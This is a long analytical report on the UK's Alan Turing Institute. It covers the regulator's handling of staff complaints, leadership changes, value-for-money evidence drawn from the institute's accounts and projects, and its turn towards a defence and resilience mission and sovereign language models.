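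Opening a case was not unusual. Civil Society's *Charity whistleblowing disclosures rise to record levels* (2026) reports that in the year to March 2026 the Commission received 594 whistleblowing disclosures and opened 465 compliance cases where it saw a serious risk. It gave advice to the trustees of 23 charities, so advice seems to have been much less common. The figures may not be directly comparable, because some cases were probably still open and the 23 charities may include some that never had a case. Even so, the Commission does not seem to close cases routinely with formal advice.

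The Commission had closed a similar case a month earlier. Civil Society's *Regulator ends intervention at international development charity* (2026) reported that the Commission had looked into claims of a "toxic" workplace at World Vision UK and was satisfied that the charity had taken steps to address them. It closed the case with advice to the trustees and said it might take further action if they did not follow it. The Commission can evidently give advice even when it is fairly content with a charity's response.

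The Commission thought the Turing's trustees needed formal guidance, which is difficult to reconcile with Gurr's claim that the concerns had no substance. It also decided that the problems did not call for an inquiry, which counts against the most alarming reading of the complaint. If it had found good evidence that leaders were stealing from the charity, it would very likely have gone further than advice.

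The leaders could still have been at fault in other ways. The Commission's job is to make sure that trustees run a charity properly, and it does not usually settle disputes between employees and managers. The staff could therefore be right about the culture even if the Commission never said so.

The content of the advice would help to settle the matter. According to the Charity Commission's *Case concluding statements*, the Commission reports publicly on casework short of an inquiry only in exceptional cases, such as when there is significant public interest. But the trustees could publish the advice themselves, with any confidential details removed. They have good reason to do so, since taxpayers provide most of the institute's income and Gurr made a public claim about the same complaints.

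### Why Innes and Gurr left

Innes announced on 4 September 2025 that she would leave later in the year. She said it was "the right time for new leadership", with the new strategy and the reorganisation nearing completion, according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025). Gurr thanked her for making the institute's priorities "streamlined and focused". Neither mentioned the complaint to the Commission or the minister's call that summer for a change in leadership.

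The official reason for her resignation may be true, since chief executives often leave at the end of a restructuring. But Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) put her resignation in the context of that pressure, and a minister's letter and an open regulatory case probably played some part. She had been in the job for little more than two years. Nobody has shown that the board or the government forced her out.

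The chief technology officer had also left. But Girolami, one of the three people staff had addressed in the March 2024 letter, became interim chief executive, so the change of leadership was less complete than the employee quoted by Packer wanted.

Gurr had given the BBC no sign that he would consider resigning, even if the Commission found problems. The Commission closed its case in March 2026. On 1 April the institute announced that he was leaving to chair the Competition and Markets Authority, for a five-year term according to Research Live, and UKRI published the outcome of its review the next day. The new job is enough to explain his departure, although the timing invites suspicion, and a government that blamed him for serious misconduct would be unlikely to put him in charge of the competition regulator. Vanessa Lawrence, a co-deputy chair, took over in the interim.

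### The 2023 and 2026 faults compared

If the 2023 reviewers were right about the cause, changing the constitution should have corrected at least some of the faults. The reviewers' findings can be compared with the April 2026 panel's five recommendations.

| Subject | 2023 panel and auditors | April 2026 panel | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | End the vetoes and the founders' control | Strengthen governance | Recurs, but the vetoes had gone |
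| Priorities | Say which activities will stop | Make prioritisation transparent | Recurs |
| Outsiders | Make the board more representative and the institute easier to work with | Engage stakeholders, including on the board | Recurs |
| Money | Agree a financial plan and performance indicators | Agree a value for money framework | Recurs in a broader form |
| Outside advice | Find a way to obtain external strategic advice | Reinstate external scientific advice and scrutiny | Recurs, perhaps in a worse form |
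| Mission | Pursue three grand challenges | Pursue one mission with security at its core | New |
| Staff | Plan staffing and diversify senior posts | No recommendation published | Unclear |

The row on outside advice is the most informative. In 2023 the panel interviewed members of three advisory groups at the institute, including one for science and innovation. By 2026 UKRI was talking about "reinstating" external scientific advice. If it meant the science and innovation group, that group was lost after the reviewers had asked for more outside help, and while the institute was deciding which projects to close. The constitution did not require this, so it would be a failure of leadership.

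The row on staff should not reassure anyone. UKRI published only a summary, and the panel may not have examined staff relations at all.

The governance row is harder to interpret, because "governance" may refer to different faults in 2023 and 2026. In 2023 it mainly meant the vetoes and the founders' control over the board, but in 2026 it can't have meant the vetoes. The second panel might have thought that the universities still had too much influence, which would be a fault of structure, or that the trustees had supervised the executives badly, which would be a fault of leadership.

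Innes became chief executive in July 2023, during the first review, and the new constitution followed seven months later. The 2023 panel's confidence in her approach was a forecast, because most of what it examined had happened under her predecessor, Adrian Smith. The faults that recurred after both changes show that a new chief executive and new voting rules were not enough together, but they don't show which of the two was inadequate.

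Some of the institute's leadership and structure stayed the same across the 2023 and 2026 reviews. Gurr was chair from July 2022 until April 2026, and Girolami was chief scientist throughout. The same five universities remained Members, and EPSRC remained both a Member and the main funder. Gurr's long tenure fits the staff's view that the trouble was at the top, though it shifts some of the blame from the chief executive to the board that supervised her. The universities' continuing role fits the structural view. EPSRC's part is easily overlooked. The 2023 panel wanted it to agree performance indicators with the institute, but in 2026 the two still had no satisfactory way to judge value for money.

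The next few years will be a fairer test. The institute has a new chief executive, George Williamson, and Gurr has left, but as far as anyone has announced, the universities are still Members and the 2024 constitution still applies. If independent assessors again find that outsiders can't tell how the institute chooses its projects, it will be difficult to keep blaming Innes and Gurr. The Members and EPSRC would then have to consider whether universities should have reserved powers over a national institute at all. If the faults disappear, the staff will have a good claim to have been right, although the new mission and closer attention from UKRI might also have helped.

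## Whether the public got value for money

The April 2026 panel found the institute's value for money "not yet satisfactory", although EPSRC and the institute had not agreed how to measure it. British public bodies usually start with three tests of value for money. Economy is whether an organisation pays a reasonable price for staff, buildings and equipment, efficiency is how much it produces for each pound it spends, and effectiveness is whether it achieves its aims.

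An organisation can pass all three tests and still be a poor use of public money if the same sum would have done more elsewhere. The alternative to the Turing might be £20m a year of ordinary university grants or a bigger AI team at the Met Office.

### Why research is hard to judge

Economy is the easiest test to apply here but the least important. The institute's lease payments came to £1.15m in 2024-25, or about £500 per square metre if they were all for its space at the British Library. Moving somewhere half the price would save about 1% of its spending. Most of the money goes on people, and keeping wages low is poor value if the best engineers leave.

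To measure efficiency, a funder needs something to count. Counting papers rewards a team that splits one good paper into three. Counting software tools would rank a team with fifty tools that nobody uses above a team with one that every hospital uses.

Effectiveness takes years to show, and the panel judged the Alan Turing Institute's new strategy before the institute itself expected big results. In its 2024-25 accounts, which the trustees approved in December 2025, the institute said it was "targeting impact at scale from 2026-27". UKRI published the panel's verdict on the second day of that financial year. But the institute was eleven years old by then, so some of its earlier research should already have been in use.

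Credit for a result is also hard to assign. A weather model might depend on a university's researchers, the Met Office's data and the institute's engineers. If each organisation claims the whole benefit, adding up their claims counts it three times. The fairer measure is what the country would have lost without the institute, but nobody can observe that directly.

The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, has found the same difficulty elsewhere in UKRI. Its report *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026) examined the business cases for projects such as laboratories and supercomputers. These normally include a benefit-cost ratio, the value of the expected benefits divided by the cost. When choosing between projects, officials got more help from the strategic case, which explains why a project is worth doing. They did not rely mainly on the ratios because the benefits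 of novel research were too hard to put a price on.

The watchdog says that it produced savings and other benefits worth about £53 for every pound it cost in 2024. An AI institute's work is harder to value because very little of it can be priced in the same way.

### What the accounts show

The figures below come from the institute's consolidated accounts, which include its trading subsidiary. The institute has restated some of the figures for 2023-24.

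| | 2023-24 | 2024-25 |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | £44.2m | £49.0m |
| Income from UKRI | £19.6m | £22.7m |
| Total spending | £53.0m | £58.1m |
| Direct research costs | £28.3m | £31.9m |
| Grants to universities and other bodies | £13.7m | £14.6m |
| Support costs | £8.7m | £8.9m |
| Workshops, conferences and fundraising | £2.2m | £2.7m |
| Staff costs (already included in the spending above) | £29.1m | £31.5m |
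| Deficit | £8.8m | £9.2m |
| Reserves at the end of the year | £37.5m | £28.3m |
| Average number of employees | 438 | 433 |

UKRI supplied 46% of the Institute's income in 2024-25. Most of this was the core grant from EPSRC, which came to £17.8m after small adjustments. The previous year's core grant was £10.0m, though EPSRC also gave £5m for environmental research that year.

Support costs, such as finance, IT and legal work, made up 15% of spending, which doesn't look high. Legal fees within that total rose from £0.18m to £0.66m during the reorganisation.

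The institute classed 144 of its 433 employees as "science and innovation", with another 175 in "science and innovation – support" and 98 in operational teams. A critic could cite these figures as a sign of poor value, but the accounts do not say what the 175 do. Some may be research engineers or programme managers, whose work is part of the research. The total also leaves out the university academics whom the institute pays through grants.

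The institute spent £18m more than it received over the two years, about the same as a year's core grant. It covered the deficits from reserves, including money that funders had given for particular projects in earlier years. The institute says the 2024-25 deficit came from starting new projects while it was still reviewing the old ones. Delay in deciding which projects to keep therefore cost it money, although the accounts do not show how much it spent on projects that it later closed.

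The institute was not close to running out of money. In March 2025 it had £11.1m in free reserves (money not set aside for a particular purpose), above the £9.2m minimum set by its own policy. Its outside auditor gave a clean opinion, meaning that the accounts were a fair record of its finances, but this opinion does not cover whether the institute spent the money well.

### The same results at three prices

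The £100m grant averages £20m a year, equal to 41% of the institute's income in 2024-25, or about £46,000 per employee. The average employee cost about £73,000, including pension and other employment costs, so the grant would not pay for all the staff even if none of it went on rent or research grants.

Suppose that a year of the institute's work brings the public benefits worth £40m. (This number is invented, since nobody has published a real estimate.) The return then depends heavily on which money counts as the cost:

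- Against the £20m grant, each pound brings £2.00 of benefit.
- Against the £37.1m that the institute received from government grants and contracts of all kinds, each pound brings £1.08.
- Against all £49.0m of income, each pound brings 82p.

Supporters and critics could reach opposite verdicts on the same work by counting different costs and benefits. If the cost is the grant alone, only the results that the grant made possible should count as benefits. NATS, the air traffic control company, pays for much of the research on AI controllers, so it would be wrong to credit all of that research to EPSRC's £20m. Counting all the institute's income as the cost would overstate what taxpayers spent, because some of that money came from companies and charities.

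The £37.1m is probably the best starting point for judging value to the taxpayer, but it still includes both grants and contracts. Under a contract, a department buys a specific piece of work and can judge for itself whether the price was fair. An assessor could reasonably exclude the contracts and the work done under them, and judge the rest separately. Income also understates the cost in a year when the institute was drawing on its reserves. Against the £58.1m it spent, the return in this example would be 69p per pound.

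Another defence of the grant is that it attracts other money, as EPSRC's 2023 panel wanted. In 2024-25 the institute received £1.75 of other income for every pound of core grant, but £1.08 of that also came from the British state and the other 67p came from elsewhere.

### Weather forecasts and digital hearts

Most public information about the institute's results comes from its own annual reports, so their contents are best treated as claims by an interested party. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* says that FastNet, the forecasting model it built with the Met Office, was about as accurate as the Met Office's existing global model for temperature, humidity, pressure and other atmospheric variables. The comparison does not show how well FastNet predicts the storms and floods that people most need to know about, and the report does not say how many days ahead the forecasts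 went.

The institute clearly contributed a lot to FastNet, and the price looks low. It set aside £1.6m of its general funds for the partnership and had spent about half by March 2025, though the Met Office also had costs. FastNet could be excellent value if it goes into daily service. In the 2024-25 report, however, the institute still described the first major use of AI by a national weather service as a target.

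Aardvark, the Cambridge model, has a more precise result. According to the institute, its global forecasts were as accurate as those of the US weather service's main system, while using about a tenth of the available data. It can forecast up to ten days ahead and was described in a paper in *Nature*. The institute says that it supported the Cambridge researchers, which suggests that they deserve most of the credit. But Richard Turner, who speaks for the project in the annual report, is also the institute's research lead for AI weather prediction, so his work is hard to divide between the two employers. The team's work in Ghana and Senegal took the model beyond a laboratory demonstration, but the report does not mention anyone relying on it yet.

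The heart research has so far produced scientific findings rather than better treatment. The institute's researchers worked with King's College London and Imperial College London to build more than 3,800 digital hearts and study how the heart's electrical properties change with age, sex and obesity. The findings may help explain why these factors affect the risk of heart disease. The work could eventually help doctors, but the institute described it as laying the groundwork for use in the NHS and did not report that any hospital was treating patients with it.

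The cost of the heart models is also hard to establish. The institute includes some of the work in a wider digital twins programme, which also covers infrastructure and the natural environment. It says the programme had £26m of investment. One of the programme's tools, AutoEmulate, was first developed to speed up heart simulations and now works for other kinds of simulation too. An assessment that counted only benefits to heart patients would leave out these other uses.

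### Air traffic control and defence

Customers have paid for much of the air traffic and defence work. This is useful evidence of its value, because people are less likely to keep paying for a project out of politeness than to praise it.

Project Bluebird, the institute's air traffic project with NATS and the University of Exeter, uses a digital twin of British airspace to simulate aircraft paths. In summer 2023, controllers and AI agents worked together in this simulation on traffic situations from historical data. The trials tested whether people and AI could work side by side, but the annual report gives no results for safety, delays or fuel.

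The institute received about £1.5m from NATS in 2024-25. EPSRC appears to have added £0.7m, and the project spent £3.1m that year. NATS evidently thinks the research is worth pursuing, but it is not yet using the system to direct aircraft. In the 2023 review, EPSRC described the project as delivering an AI system "capable of controlling a section of airspace in live trials". Two years later the institute still called this an ambition, and it planned "shadow" trials, in which the AI normally makes decisions about real traffic while human controllers keep directing the aircraft.

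The defence and security subsidiary's income rose from £10.3m to £14.4m in one year. The agencies, which can see the secret results, bought more. This is probably the best evidence of value in the accounts, though it would be stronger if the agencies had chosen the institute over rivals in open competition.

The public results are harder to assess. The institute's defence AI centre, which the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funds, worked with the American non-profit MITRE on two handbooks about testing AI systems by attacking and then defending them. Another team ran an exercise to see how senior national security officials would respond to intelligence reports produced with AI. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation had commissioned the research, and Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, promised to "carefully consider" the findings. The work reached the right people,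 but it isn't clear what they did differently afterwards.

Smoke and Mirrors, the tool that tricks malware into attacking a decoy, was still in development in 2024-25. The annual report gives no detection rate and names no power or water company using it. The praise in the report comes from someone at the National Cyber Security Centre, which received £0.48m in grants from the institute that year. The centre is therefore not an independent judge, though there is nothing improper about partners paying each other for research. The accounts don't show what the grants were for.

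Some of the clearest evidence of use comes from less prominent projects. According to the 2023-24 report, the State of Mexico and the United Nations Development Programme in Colombia were using an institute tool that estimates how public spending affects development goals. HSBC was using the institute's methods to protect privacy when it shared artificial financial data internally. Neither project is among the five missions the institute listed a year later. The institute may have given up some of its more useful work when it narrowed its programme, and someone should have checked this before it decided which projects to drop.

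### How far the evidence supports the verdict

The public evidence supports a fairly modest version of the panel's verdict, that the institute had not shown it was good value. The 2023 reviewers found weak financial oversight, and the institute overclaimed £0.84m from a separate EPSRC grant in 2023-24, which it repaid in September 2025. None of its prominent projects had clearly reached routine use by the end of 2025, though several looked promising.

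Saying that the money was wasted would be a much bigger claim. Showing that would require comparing the institute with an alternative, and no one has published such a comparison. The 2023 panel found that some programmes added little to university research, and the public probably got poor value from those. But the panel did not publish a list of them or say what they cost, so outsiders can't tell whether they were a small part of the budget or most of it.

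The April 2026 panel could have learned more by asking for the cost of each project, the institute's reports to EPSRC and the opinions of the security agencies. It may also have seen the grant's performance indicators, which Lord Vallance's September 2025 answer did not include, according to Parallel Parliament's record. Without those indicators, it is impossible to tell whether the institute missed its targets or never had clear ones. The institute would be mainly to blame for missing clear targets, but EPSRC would share the blame if the targets were vague or had never been set.

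Times Higher Education reported "positive progress" on value for money in November, but this does not show whether the public got good value, because an organisation can make progress from a good position or a poor one.

### What the framework should contain

As of early December 2026, the institute and EPSRC do not appear to have published the value for money framework that UKRI wanted them to agree on.

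The government has been more open about other spending on AI. According to Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), ministers will judge the fund partly by whether it helps important AI companies grow and stay in Britain, and by how much private investment it attracts. These measures suit a fund that buys shares in companies, but they would miss most of what a research charity does. UKRI's own AI strategy is a closer model. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the science minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that UKRI would publish and update a delivery plan for the strategy, and track progress with a quarterly scorecard and an annual review.

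For the institute, the framework should start with the full cost of each mission, including staff time and a share of the rent, and show how much came from the core grant, other public money and private partners. This would prevent the argument over which money to count. Costing staff time would require reliable timesheets, which the institute did not have for some projects in 2023.

Each mission should also have a short written account of what would happen without the institute. Whoever writes it should consult those best placed to disagree, such as a rival university or a company that sells something similar. Before EPSRC pays for more digital hearts, it should know whether Imperial College London would have built the existing ones anyway.

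The aims should name a user and a date. For example, the Met Office could agree to start running the FastNet model every day by March 2028, provided its forecasts, including those for storms, were at least as accurate as the existing ones. The Met Office could then report how much computing it had saved. This is a better test than counting papers or asking partners whether they are satisfied.

Researchers can't promise that fundamental research will have a user by a fixed date, so independent scientists should judge whether it is original and worth continuing. The institute would have to appoint them, because its trustees disbanded its Scientific Advisory Board in 2021-22 and had not replaced it by March 2024. An assessor with security clearance could examine secret defence work and publish its cost and an overall rating without revealing the details.

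EPSRC will also need help to avoid being too optimistic. The National Audit Office found that UKRI had at first done too little to challenge optimistic plans from its research councils, which wanted their own projects to go ahead. One project to upgrade a research aircraft had spent £46m of its £49m budget when UKRI decided to take the aircraft out of service. EPSRC is both a funder and a Member of the institute, which gives it reasons to be optimistic here too. Someone outside both organisations should check the forecasts, and the framework should say in advance what would make EPSRC stop paying for a mission.

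## Whether the institute's new direction answers the review

By early December 2026, about seven months after George Williamson was due to take over as chief executive, the institute had a new mission and was rebuilding its board. It was also hiring for defence work and for a programme on British language models. The public evidence does not show that it has fully met any of the April panel's five recommendations, though it has started work on some.

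| Recommendation | Public evidence by early December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A single mission with resilience, security and defence at its core | A new mission on national resilience, with research still spread over several fields | Begun |
| Transparent prioritisation and stronger governance | A search for a chair and trustees, but no published criteria for choosing projects | Governance begun, prioritisation not shown |
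| External scientific advice and scrutiny | No known announcement of new advisers | Not shown |
| Engagement with stakeholders, including on the board | A search for a trustee with defence and security experience | Begun |
| A value for money framework | A press report of "positive progress", but no published framework | Not shown |

"Not shown" means only that nobody appears to have published the evidence. EPSRC may have agreed a framework privately, and the institute may have appointed scientific advisers without announcing it. The institute could settle the question of scientific advice by naming the advisers and saying what they have reviewed.

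### A chief executive from the intelligence world

Williamson used to run the government unit that builds gadgets for Britain's spy agencies, according to *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026). That background fits Peter Kyle's July 2025 request for leaders whose experience suited a security mission. It is also relevant to the panel's complaint about delivery, because a unit that supplies spies has to find out what they need before it starts building. It is probably less useful for choosing between fundamental research projects, so the missing scientific advisers matter more under him than they would under a career academic.

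He is strengthening the engineering side. The Alan Turing Institute's *Chief Technology Officer*, a job advert from September 2026, describes the role as taking research "from prototype to secure, scalable and sustainable deployment". In October the institute was also recruiting a new Applied Engineering team to turn research into tools for intelligence and defence analysts. Its *Vacancy Search Results* described the defence programme as one that "builds capability that gets used, not just published". Strengthening engineering is the most direct answer so far to the panel's finding on delivery, although in the autumn it still consisted mostly of unfilled posts.

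The board is less settled. Vanessa Lawrence became interim chair when Doug Gurr left in April, and the institute invited applications for a permanent chair until 27 July. The role is paid, takes about 30 days a year and requires security clearance. The institute does not appear to have announced an appointment by early December. Vetting can take months, so the delay may not mean the search has gone badly, but Williamson has had to plan the institute's future without a permanent chair.

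In May the Alan Turing Institute also advertised for at least two trustees. It mainly wanted people who could oversee finance and staffing, chair committees or act as deputy chair, and treated a defence background as a bonus. By September it was looking for two again, and its *Appointment of Non-Executive Director and Member of the Board of Trustees* listed senior expertise in defence, security and resilience as one of two priorities. The other was experience of leading HR, which makes sense after two years of disputes with staff.

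A trustee from defence, such as a retired general, would partly meet the recommendation on stakeholders, but couldn't represent the power companies or the universities outside the founding five.

### The plan due in September

UKRI said it would help the institute produce a plan and critical success factors by September 2026. Neither body appears to have published them, but a plan may well exist, because the institute changed how it described itself that month. Its trustee advert of 8 September still used its wording from May, about developing "trusted, reliable AI" for defence, national security, climate and critical infrastructure. By 25 September it was telling candidates for chief technology officer that its mission was "to secure the UK's national resilience for the age of AI".

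The panel had asked for resilience, security and defence to be at the core of the mission, but the institute's new sentence includes only resilience. The rest is about helping the country to "understand, withstand and respond to" the risks and opportunities of a changing world. This is too broad to set a clear direction, since almost any decent research could help a country understand its opportunities.

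The institute's "Transformative Resilience Goals" might narrow this down. In October the institute told applicants for a senior research post that their work would have to fit these goals, but it does not appear to have published a list or a definition. Judging by the name, they may be a few large targets shared by several departments, which would be a sensible way to run one mission in an institute that still has separate teams for defence, the environment and fundamental research. The goals could also serve as success factors if each has an intended user and a target date, but if they are only themes, they will limit the programme no more than the three grand challenges did.

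The institute can't claim its earlier cuts as a response to the April panel. In the September trustee advert, it wrote that it had moved "from a broad portfolio of over 100 projects to a focused programme" after an independent review. It had used the same words in May, before Williamson could have changed much, so it was presumably referring to the 2024-25 closures and the quinquennial review that preceded them.

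Publishing the plan would help to meet the recommendation on transparent prioritisation. UKRI and the institute agreed to set success factors so that everyone would know in advance how the institute would be judged, but if they keep the factors private, outsiders can't tell whether the institute met them or someone weakened them later. The published plan would have to leave out details of intelligence work, but it could still include the criteria for choosing projects.

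### AI that nobody can switch off

Since taking over, Williamson has mainly argued in public for sovereign AI. In October 2026 he told the Guardian, in an interview that Stan summarised, that Britain should not "depend solely on systems we can't inspect or control", or on systems that somebody else could restrict or turn off. He said that defence, national security, critical infrastructure and healthcare already rely on AI, and that Britain should have some AI it can use without anyone's permission.

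His warning came four months after the US government blocked foreign access to the two most advanced models from Anthropic, an American AI company. The Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw them, and they were back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Most offices could manage without a chatbot for nineteen days, but a hospital might not manage without the software that reads its scans, nor might a team that lost its AI tools while fighting off a cyber-attack.

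The episode shows that Britain can lose access to foreign AI at short notice, but training its own is not the only way to keep a system running. In a paper from the University of Surrey, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski accept the danger of a "foreign kill switch" but consider frontier AI "made in the UK" impossible. They propose that Britain run foreign frontier models on British machines, put the loss of access on the national risk registers and negotiate guarantees with other governments.

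Running a model locally would help, since nobody abroad could then cut the connection. But the developer would first have to hand over the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and the US government could use export controls to stop that too.

Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can download the weights, and the developer cannot switch off a downloaded copy. Britain could store copies today at very little cost. However, many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and it is hard to check a model for hidden faults without knowing what went into its training. A British model would come with known training data and a team in the country who could repair it. This is a better reason to build one than the fear of a switch-off.

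Williamson said the institute could not match the biggest companies' budgets but could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups. The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026), published three months before the American block, similarly called a British equivalent of ChatGPT a mistake because of the capital needed to compete with the United States and China. It proposed a national open-source AI lab instead. In 2023 Blair and Hague had wanted to wind down the Turing's AI work. The institute is now moving towards work that Blair's organisation wants done, though ministers could easily give that work to another body.

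### The language model programme

On 23 October 2026 the Alan Turing Institute advertised for a "distinguished scientist" to lead its work on sovereign language models, at a salary of £96,000 to £115,000. The job covers the whole process of making a model. The team will prepare training data that complies with the law and do "medium-scale pre-training", in which a model learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. It will then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, and distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one.

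The institute also wants models that can run on limited hardware. Such models would suit a warship or an electricity substation, where the connection to a data centre may be poor or too risky to use. The programme addresses the old complaint that the institute had missed language models, though it comes nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared.

In November the institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), its policy research group on security, published a roadmap proposing a medium-sized British open-weight model. The proposal closely fits Williamson's argument, but it can't count as independent support, because the institute he runs would be an obvious candidate to build the model. Open weights would suit start-ups, which could use the model without asking permission, but foreign states could download it too, so the institute would have to withhold any version trained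 on secret data.

The institute could probably afford a model of this kind. A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations needed for pre-training by multiplying six by the number of parameters in the model (the learned numbers also called weights) and by the number of word fragments it reads. For 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments, this comes to 1.8 trillion trillion calculations. If one AI chip performs 400 trillion a second in practice, the run takes about 1.25 million chip-hours, which would cost £2.5m at £2 an hour. These inputs are illustrative, and failed runs, data and salaries could multiply the cost several times, but it would still be far below the hundreds of millions of dollars that Blair and Hague cited for a frontier model.

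It is less clear who would use the institute's models. Most British start-ups will prefer a stronger foreign model for as long as they can get one. The institute also has a domestic rival in Cosine, the start-up building Lumen Sovereign. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cosine is using Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol. The state is therefore already helping one British model. Under Kyle's test, the institute should not do work that industry is willing to do, so it would have to show that its models do something Cosine's won't, such as running on cheap equipment at a water plant or giving researchers a system whose internals they can inspect.

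### One mission or a renamed portfolio?

A mission narrows an institute's work only if the institute turns some work down because of it. A year after the October 2025 programme, the institute's job adverts still covered every field in that programme except health, and had added language models and "strategic capabilities". Its sustainability mission includes cutting transport emissions, which is worthwhile but hard to describe as national resilience.

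The vacancies suggest a bigger change than the list of subjects does. Of the seven latest jobs that the Alan Turing Institute showed alongside its trustee advert in May, five were in environmental research and none in defence. Of the eight it showed in September, none were in the environment and four were in defence. All four were in Cheltenham, where GCHQ has its headquarters. In late October, at least three of the institute's nine vacancies were in defence. Vacancies are only a rough guide, since a team that has just lost people advertises more jobs than a fully staffed one.

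The institute also has a directorate called "Legacy Projects". In October it was still hiring a researcher there for a programme on trustworthy AI in financial services, presumably because it has commitments to its partners. But putting such work in a separate directorate suggests that someone has decided which projects no longer fit the institute's direction.

The institute has done more than rename its portfolio. It is recruiting more for defence, mentions health less when describing itself, and has separated out some older work. But it still doesn't have the single mission that the panel asked for. It could argue that its work serves resilience in a broad sense, but it would need to publish how much it spends on each field and which resilience goal each project serves.

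### The November finding of "positive progress"

Times Higher Education reported on 30 November 2026 that a review had found "positive progress" towards better value for money and that the institute was on the right trajectory after a turbulent period. UKRI and the institute do not appear to have published the review or announced its result, so it is unclear who carried it out, what evidence they used, and whether it was the independent assessment that UKRI had promised.

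The label "midterm review" suggests the April panel, but the date and the warmer tone fit an assessment of the September plan. Times Higher Education also called it an "academic review", which could describe either. A new assessment seems slightly more likely, but this is too uncertain to mark the recommendation as met, or even as begun.

If it was the promised assessment, it came only two months after the plan was due, too soon to show whether, for example, a power company had come to rely on one of the institute's tools. UKRI also promised to assess the whole plan and its success factors, so a good finding on value for money would not show whether the institute had met the other four recommendations.

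### What the other AI bodies leave for the Turing

The government has been giving a good deal of resilience work to other organisations. In October 2026, ministers announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the AI Security Institute was testing the latest advanced models. The institute was also working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which can carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Two pilots had used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems, and ministers planned to extend the pilots. The Turing was not among the four bodies that issued the announcement.

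The overlap is greatest in testing. The Turing offers "independent evaluation" of AI in its advert for the language model post, and argues that Britain needs to scrutinise frontier systems closely enough to make them safe. The AI Security Institute already does this work with developers and the US government, and the October budget gave it another £120m. The Turing is a charity outside government, so it could offer a second opinion, but ministers are unlikely to pay for two large testing programmes.

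Williamson may not want the Turing to work on loss of control, in which autonomous AI systems escape human oversight. He told the Guardian that he had seen no convincing evidence for the percentages some people in the industry give for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. Two days after Stan reported this, the Cabinet Office said it was considering stronger legal protection against loss of control. The two positions are compatible, because someone can doubt the percentages without denying the risk. But his scepticism gives the Turing a reason to leave the subject to the AI Security Institute and concentrate on the attacks and outages that infrastructure companies already face.

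That leaves the Turing a distinct job in protecting industrial control systems, forecasting floods and storms, building small models and doing research for the intelligence agencies. None of these tasks fits the AI Security Institute well, since it was set up to test other people's models. But the tasks are rather different from one another, so the Turing's most distinctive work does not form an obvious single mission.

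The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce could help decide whether the new direction answers the review. Saran (2026) reported in July, in *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair*, that Vallance would lead it, drawing on lessons from the Covid-19 taskforce. As science minister he had told the Lords that the institute needed to become more focused, so he knows its weaknesses well. If his taskforce gives the Turing substantial work, that will be good evidence that the government sees a role for the institute. There is no public sign of such work yet.

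Sovereign AI might offer the Turing an opening. In October 2026 the Council for Science and Technology, whose 2013 letter led to the Turing's creation, urged the government to develop an AI sovereignty plan, warning that Britain could otherwise become a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). Later that month the trade body UKAI called the government's approach too fragmented (Woollacott, 2026, *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*). The Turing can supply research for a coordinated plan, but it has no authority over departments or companies, so the taskforce or the Cabinet Office would have to coordinate them.

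### Money after March 2029

Neither UKRI nor ministers appear to have said what will follow the £100m grant. Kyle had suggested reviewing the institute's longer-term funding as early as 2026, but he has since changed jobs and his old department has closed. It is unclear whether that review has happened or whether the midterm review replaced it. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* puts the government's separate plan for sovereign AI at £1.1bn, but it is also unclear whether any of that money will reach the Turing.

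The institute is hiring as if it expects to continue. The language model post and the Cheltenham defence posts are all permanent, and the institute has told prospective trustees that they will lay the foundations for "the next decade of impact". If the grant ended, defence contracts could probably pay for the Cheltenham staff. The language model team would be at greater risk because a free model for start-ups brings in no income. The institute also expects the team's leader to help find the funding and computing power.

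In 2023 the quinquennial panel criticised EPSRC for funding the institute one year at a time. To avoid doing that again, EPSRC would have to decide on a new grant well before March 2029, probably by early 2028. By then the language model team might have had little more than a year to build anything.
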